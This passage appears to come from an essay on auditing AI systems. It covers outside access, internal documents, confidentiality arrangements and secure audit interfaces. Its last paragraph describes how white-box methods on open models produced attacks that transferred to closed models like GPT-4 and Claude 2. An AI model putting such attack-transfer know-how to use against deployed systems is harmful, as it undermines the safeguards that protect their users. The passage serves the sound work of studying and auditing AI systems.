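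Outside-the-box access mostly helps an auditor decide where to look. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose ranking formula around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and abuse. Facebook didn't notice the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have suspected the problem earlier, but would have had to look at what the system showed people to confirm it.

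Documents are also the natural source of evidence about responsibility. A record that the bank's supplier knew about a gap and released the model anyway would be evidence about intent, which neither queries nor weights can show. The results of a developer's internal tests also let an outside auditor skip those tests and concentrate on what they left out.

Companies object that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run white-box analyses through a special interface without holding the weights, or work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Alternatively, auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, and the company would run them on the real one. Designing an interface that is flexible and secure remains an open problem, since some kinds of internal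 information would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

Journalists and most academics have no arrangements for white-box access to closed models, but they can apply white-box methods to an open model and then test the results on a closed one. This approach produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Biases may not transfer between models as well as attacks do. Still, an auditor could use an open model to find applications in which changing the applicant's name changes the decision, and submit those first to a bank's closed model.
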